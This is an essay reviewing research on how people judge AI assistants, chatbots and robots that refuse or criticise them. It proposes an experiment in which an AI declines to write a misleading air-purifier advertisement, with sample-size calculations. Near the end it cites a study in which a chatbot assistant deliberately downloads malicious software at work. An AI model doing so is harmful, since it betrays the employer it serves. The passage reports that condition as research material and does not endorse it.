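Crolic and colleagues attribute this penalty to disappointed expectations rather than resentment of a humanlike machine. People expected Jamie to be more effective than the Automated Customer Service Center, but afterward they thought the two had performed about equally well. When the chatbot solved the problem, angry customers thought as highly of Jamie's company as of the one with the plain chatbot. The penalty also disappeared when the chatbot first warned people that it was "just a bot" and that they shouldn't get their hopes up.

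Disappointed hopes could matter a lot when the employee asks for the advertisement. A friendly assistant called Jamie might seem likely to help, so a refusal would be a bigger letdown than an error message from a text box, and an employee already furious about the deadline might punish Jamie for it. But when the manager makes the request, the employee isn't hoping for anything from the assistant. If the employee still disliked Jamie more than the text box for refusing, reproach would be a better explanation than disappointed hopes.

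### A robot supervisor called Paul

Jamie never criticized customers, but the robot supervisor in *When your boss is a robot* (Yam, Goh and colleagues, 2022) criticized 179 students in person. The students took a quiz about obscure football facts and then played a passing game. Some had a robot called Paul, with an animated face and an American accent, while others had Robot 17,541, with a blank screen and a mechanical voice. However well they did, the robot told them that their scores were very bad and that they were dragging down their team.

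At the end, each student could turn a dial to divert power from the robot. According to the instructions, the highest setting would put it into something like a coma. Before receiving any criticism, students had rated Paul higher than the plain robot on agency (5.41 against 4.92 out of 7). Students who saw more agency in the robot found its feedback more abusive, and those who found it more abusive took away more power. Yam and colleagues conclude that human features can backfire when a robot gives negative feedback.

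Yet students did not find Paul more abusive overall or take more power from him. The correlations between the robot's human features and these two reactions were −0.01 and 0.01. They were also close to zero in a second experiment, in which 164 students watched the robot criticize somebody else.

Paul's human features may have had opposite effects that canceled out, making the criticism seem more deliberate but the robot more pleasant in some other way. Or making a robot more humanlike may not make its criticism hurt more. Students who credit robots with thought may take a robot's remarks more seriously, whatever it looks like. The experiments don't show which explanation is right, and the criticism was about being bad at football trivia, which is not a moral fault.

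### Why a human touch might help

People often respond better to machines with human features when the machines aren't criticizing them. An article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology describes research in which people who saw a service robot as more humanlike credited it with more feelings, liked it more and forgave its errors more easily. An employee who thinks the assistant is wrong about the advertisement might likewise forgive it sooner if it is friendly.

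People might also see a machine's objection as more legitimate if the machine seems to have a mind, since they may dislike moral decisions by machines partly because machines seem not to think or feel. Banks's *Mixed evidence of a Moral Mind Heuristic in Zero-History HRI* examined whether people who see a mind in an unfamiliar humanoid robot also see it as moral and trustworthy. One study found that the three judgments go together, but Banks describes the overall pattern as unstable.

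Giving a machine apparent feelings doesn't reliably make people accept it, as Bigman and Gray found with their expressive medical computer. A machine that seems to care about buyers can also seem disappointed in the person who misled them.

A warm tone has mixed effects too. *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) reports an experiment by Zhang and Zhao with 447 people in China. Each participant discussed personal stress for about six minutes with a chatbot that was either warm, using emojis and expressions of care, or formal and efficient. Participants then read a moral dilemma that was either life-and-death or less serious. The chatbot either accepted harm to one person for the sake of others or refused to cause harm.

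Tone alone had little effect on how moral the chatbot seemed. When the stakes were low, people tended to trust the warm chatbot more and to think it had more moral emotion, meaning concern and sympathy for others. When lives were at stake, they thought the formal one was more capable of moral judgment, particularly if it accepted the harm. Zhang concludes that a chatbot's style has to suit the seriousness of the situation.

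A mildly misleading advertisement is closer to the less serious dilemmas, so a warm refusal might well earn more trust than a formal one. But the chatbot was commenting on an imaginary case, and participants had done nothing it could condemn. Zhang and Zhao also didn't measure whether anyone felt judged. Participants credited the chatbot with slightly more moral emotion when it accepted the harm than when it refused, perhaps because they saw it as trying to save more lives. So a refusal on principle won't necessarily make a machine seem caring, even if it is kindly worded.

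### A tool, an assistant and a companion

Suppose the employee has handed in the advertisement, and the manager's request for a second version goes to one of three machines. The first is a bare tool that displays "Request declined: unproven health claim." The burger experiments suggest that a message on an ordinary screen causes little guilt, though they tested advice about food rather than refusals. If the same is true of refusals, the employee would probably feel little reproach from the tool, but might still start to worry about the claim.

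The second machine is a polite assistant that says, "I'm sorry, but I won't write this, because it would mislead buyers." There is good evidence that speaking in the first person makes a chatbot seem to have more of a mind. Cox and colleagues' experiment suggests that politeness reduces anger more than it reduces guilt. The employee may therefore feel more judged by this assistant than by the tool, but no angrier. Nobody has tested that prediction with a refusal.

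The third is an AI companion that the employee has talked to every evening for two years. What follows is inference, because the users who told interviewers that they felt betrayed by a chatbot had lost help they wanted, whereas this companion refuses someone else. The employee probably cares what the companion thinks and can't easily object that it doesn't know them, as people do to moral scoring by machines, so the reproach could hurt more. But the companion's past kindness could make it hurt less if it persuades the employee that the refusal isn't contempt.

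Loneliness could make the reaction stronger. Epley and colleagues theorize that people who lack human company are more likely to see a machine as human. A lonely employee may therefore be quicker to see an opinion behind the refusal and more anxious to keep the companion's approval. But two years of conversation also give the employee many chances to notice the companion's stock phrases and mistakes. Phillips and de Visser point out that experience with a machine can strengthen or weaken people's first impression of it as human.

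Despite these differences, the employee may like all three machines equally little if human features increase reproach and reduce distrust by similar amounts.

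## Has the moral-rebel experiment been run with a machine, and what would a good test look like?

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have had people do a questionable task and then shown them an AI or robot refusing the same task. Most research on machine refusals has studied users who wanted something from the machine, or onlookers such as Kuzmenko and Shvai's participants, who read about a robot refusing other people's orders.

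Briggs and Scheutz, in *How Robots Can Affect Human Behavior*, came closer by having a humanoid robot refuse aloud and show distress while a person carried out a task. The researchers measured how well this dissuaded people from going on, not whether they resented the robot. Their participants could also still stop, whereas the employee has already handed in the air purifier advertisement. And people may feel sorry for a robot in distress, which is different from feeling judged by it.

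### Turning the advertisement into an experiment

The running example needs few changes to serve as a test. Researchers would ask people to write the misleading advertisement and make clear that anyone could decline and keep the payment, because people who feel forced can tell themselves that the choice wasn't theirs. Each writer would then see how another participant or an AI writing assistant had responded to the same brief. The other participant or the assistant would have either complied or refused, which gives four main groups.

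The human and the AI would refuse in the same words, such as "I won't write this, because it would mislead buyers about their health." Neither would have seen the writer's own advertisement, and the writer would lose nothing from the refusal.

Some people will decline the job or write an honest advertisement. The researchers should remove them before assigning anyone to a group, so that their absence can't bias the comparison. They should also pilot the brief. If it is too blatant, few people will write the advertisement, and if it is too mild, the writers will have nothing to feel guilty about.

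The human refuser should be a plausible peer. The one in the failed replication was much older or younger than the participants, and Bressan thinks this may have made the refusal seem less threatening. An AI is even less of a peer, so writers might react weakly to it because it is unlike them rather than because it seems to have no opinions. Adding a human refuser of another generation and profession would help separate these explanations.

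Researchers would also have to check that participants believed the colleague was human. Anyone who suspects that a chatbot wrote the colleague's polite refusal is effectively in the AI group.

### Measuring more than liking

Besides the liking questions, the replication data that Reinhart describes include people's ratings of their own morality and of how happy they were with their choice after seeing the other person's. These questions would help distinguish Monin's three threats. A writer who feels less honest than the refuser should rate their own morality lower, while one who now doubts the advertisement should be less happy about having written it.

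To measure reproach, the researchers should ask participants whether the refuser thinks badly of people who wrote the advertisement, not just whether the refuser would dislike them. Some participants who wrote it will answer that software doesn't think anything about anybody. They may still feel judged, so the researchers should ask about that separately.

The order of the questions matters too. The original study first asked people how much they liked the refuser, which weakened its evidence, but asking first about the refuser's opinion of them may suggest the idea to them. Half the writers could answer in each order.

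Researchers need to measure participants' attitudes to AI before the experiment starts. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, people with a better opinion of AI also judged its moral role more favorably. After the researchers adjusted for those opinions, people's judgments of AI still differed between enforcing rules and making moral decisions.

### Three extra comparisons

The four main groups could show that a refusal makes people like an AI less, but not why. Three additions would narrow down the reasons.

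**Observers** would read the brief and see the same responses without writing anything. If they disliked the refusing AI as much as the writers did, a guilty conscience could not explain the dislike. One complication is that the writers would all be people who had agreed to mislead buyers, while the observers would include some who would have declined. In the second of the original experiments, observers did the task themselves after rating the other person. Replication Index sees no purpose in this, but it would let researchers leave out observers who refused to write the advertisement. (Seeing a refusal might itself make observers more likely to refuse, so the researchers should also analyze the results with everyone included.)

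**A technical refusal** would test whether people simply dislike anyone who leaves a job undone. The non-moral refuser in the sausage experiment by Cramwinckel and colleagues served much the same purpose. "I can't open the product file" would be safer wording than "I have no data on the purifier's health effects," which would remind the writers that they had none either.

A **self-affirmation** exercise would test whether the dislike depends on a threat to people's self-image. Some writers would do the eight-minute essay from the original experiment, and an online form could keep them on the page for the full eight minutes, which the replication did not do. The original experiment gave this exercise only to people who then saw the rebel, so it can't show whether the essay would have made them kinder to anyone, rebel or not. Some of the affirmed writers should therefore see a colleague or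 an AI that complied.

The table shows what each of the five sources of annoyance predicts about the drop in liking after an ethical refusal.

| Source | Refuses or complies | Writers or observers | Ethical or technical refusal | Self-affirmation | AI or human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked goal | No drop, since the writer wanted nothing | No difference | No difference | No effect | No difference |
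| Lost freedom | Small drop, if the refusal feels like pressure to withdraw the advertisement | Larger for writers | Larger for ethical | Little effect | Unclear |
| Disobedient tool | Drop for the AI | About equal | Larger for ethical | No effect | Larger for the AI |
| Machine making a moral decision | Drop for the AI | About equal | Larger for ethical | No effect | Larger for the AI |
| Reproach | Drop for both | Larger for writers | Larger for ethical | Smaller drop | Probably smaller for the AI |

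If people liked the AI less after an ethical refusal than after a technical one, that would fit four of the five explanations. Comparing writers with observers is more useful because it leaves only two explanations, reproach and lost freedom. Self-affirmation should then help separate those two, and so would asking writers whether they felt pressured.

None of these comparisons separates dislike of a disobedient tool from dislike of a machine that makes moral decisions. The researchers could separate the two by adding an AI that objects to the advertisement but writes it anyway.

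Several sources can also contribute to the same drop, so equal drops for the AI and the human would not by themselves show that people resent the two for the same reason.

### How many people it would take

Suppose refusing lowers liking by half a standard deviation for a human (*d* = 0.5) and by half as much for an AI (*d* = 0.25). The human figure is about what the failed replication found. The AI figure is a guess, but two findings give reason to expect a weaker effect. An embarrassing prescription made people worry more about being judged, but the increase was only about a quarter as large with a robot behind the counter as with a human. In six scenario experiments with 1,642 people, participants were less willing to follow moral advice from an AI supervisor than from a human one, apparently because they worried less about how the AI would evaluate them.

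Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting an effect (80% power) with a two-sided test at the 5% level. This requires a true effect about 2.8 times the standard error, the typical size of the random error in the estimate. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, the threshold for significance, and 0.84, the margin needed to exceed that threshold 80% of the time.

If ratings are measured in standard deviations and each group has *n* people, a group's average has a variance of 1/*n*. Variances add when one average is subtracted from another, so the effect of a refusal, which is the difference between two averages, has a variance of 2/*n*. The difference between the human effect and the AI effect involves four averages, so its variance is 4/*n*. Setting the effect equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for *n* gives the numbers below.

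| What the researchers want to detect | Size | Calculation | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human refusal lowers liking | 0.50 | 2 × 2.8² ÷ 0.50² | 63 |
| AI refusal lowers liking | 0.25 | 2 × 2.8² ÷ 0.25² | About 250 |
| The human effect is larger than the AI effect | 0.25 | 4 × 2.8² ÷ 0.25² | About 500 |

The main comparison therefore needs some 2,000 people across the four groups. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) provides a check on the arithmetic. It compared a human and a chatbot assistant that either deliberately downloaded malicious software at work or followed normal procedure. The researchers used a standard program to calculate that they needed 787 people to detect a small effect. With four groups, an effect of that size means a gap of 0.4 between the human and AI effects, for which the formula above gives 784.

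They recruited 866 people and excluded 139, mostly for unfinished answers and failed attention or comprehension checks. At that rate, researchers would need to recruit about 2,400 people to end up with 2,000. The replication of the moral-rebel study lost 42 of its 117 participants, and at that rate they would need to recruit more than 3,100.

The extra groups would increase the number of people needed. If a refusing AI lost 0.25 more liking among writers than among observers, detecting that gap would again take about 500 people per group. Testing whether the gap is 0.25 larger for a human refuser than for an AI would mean comparing eight averages, which would take about 1,000 people in each of eight groups.

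Small studies could easily mislead. With 63 people per group, researchers would have a good chance of detecting the human effect but only about a 17% chance of detecting the difference between human and AI. Even if they found the same drop for both, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −0.5 to +0.5, which includes an AI effect as strong as the human one and, very nearly, no AI effect at all. A finding of "no significant difference" would therefore be little evidence of whether people resent machines as they resent people.

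The opposite mistake is just as easy. Suppose people reacted equally strongly to both refusers, with an effect of 0.5 each. A study with 63 people per group would still find one effect significant and the other not about a third of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32). If only the effect for the human were significant, the researchers might conclude that people don't resent machines. To avoid this, they would have to test the difference between the two effects directly.

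### Blaming the company

Writers who resent the refusal may direct their anger at whoever made the AI. Manoli and colleagues cite an experiment by Stuart and Kneer in which 513 people read about decisions that put others at risk. When harm followed, people blamed an AI less than they blamed a human or a corporation that made the same decision. Manoli and colleagues also cite findings that people blame service robots for mistakes less than they blame the firms using them.

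If the same thing happens with refusals, asking only about the assistant could miss most of the resentment. The researchers should ask the same questions about the company that made it, including whether the people there would think badly of the writer. They could also tell some writers that the company had set a rule against health claims and tell others that the assistant had judged the brief for itself. Giving the assistant an unfamiliar name would keep people's feelings about a well-known company out of the results.

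In the second experiment by Manoli and colleagues, misconduct by an AI called Ezal worsened people's opinion of AIs in general, but the same misconduct by a human called Ezal did not affect their opinion of humans in general. It would therefore be better to have each writer rate only one AI, even though this costs more, because a refusal by one AI could lower a writer's ratings of the others.

How the AI is described also matters. People judged an unnamed chatbot assistant more harshly than a human assistant, but judged Ezal the AI less harshly than Ezal the human. A test that uses only one description might get a result that holds only for that description.

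### What it means to like a tool

The question "How much would you like the other participant as a friend?" is reasonable for a fellow student but odd for writing software. Many people would give the software the lowest score even when it complied. Its score could then hardly fall when it refused, so the researchers might wrongly conclude that people didn't resent the refusal.

A low rating can also be ambiguous, because the person may think the assistant is self-righteous or just think it doesn't work. Banks distinguishes moral badness from functional badness, as when a machine is broken or unreliable, and notes that people can read a machine's failure to respond as a refusal. The researchers should ask about the two separately, with words such as "preachy" and "faulty".

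A good test would compare a refusing AI with a complying AI, and a refusing human with a complying human, instead of comparing the AI's rating with the human's. This controls for any general preference for people over software, but it doesn't ensure that a one-point drop in ratings means the same thing for both.

Behavior may be easier to compare, because an act can cost a person the same amount of money whether it targets a machine or a human. *We'll pay to get revenge on an algorithm* (Dolan, 2026) reports experiments with more than 6,000 people, who gave up their own money to punish unfair machines as often as unfair humans. So people will act on hostility toward a machine even though it can't feel the loss.

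People may pay the same amount to punish a machine as a person, but for different reasons. Eng and Yam conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm* that people get less sense of justice from punishing a machine, though Dolan describes the evidence on this as mixed. The machines in those experiments had treated people unfairly, whereas the assistant that turns down the advertisement has not, so writers who resent it might still rarely pay to punish it.

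A milder measure would let writers choose who gets the next job, which would be unrelated to advertising. Someone who only thinks the assistant is too cautious to write copy has no reason to stop it from proofreading a recipe. But a writer who would pay a little extra to give the recipe to someone else probably has a more personal objection to the assistant.
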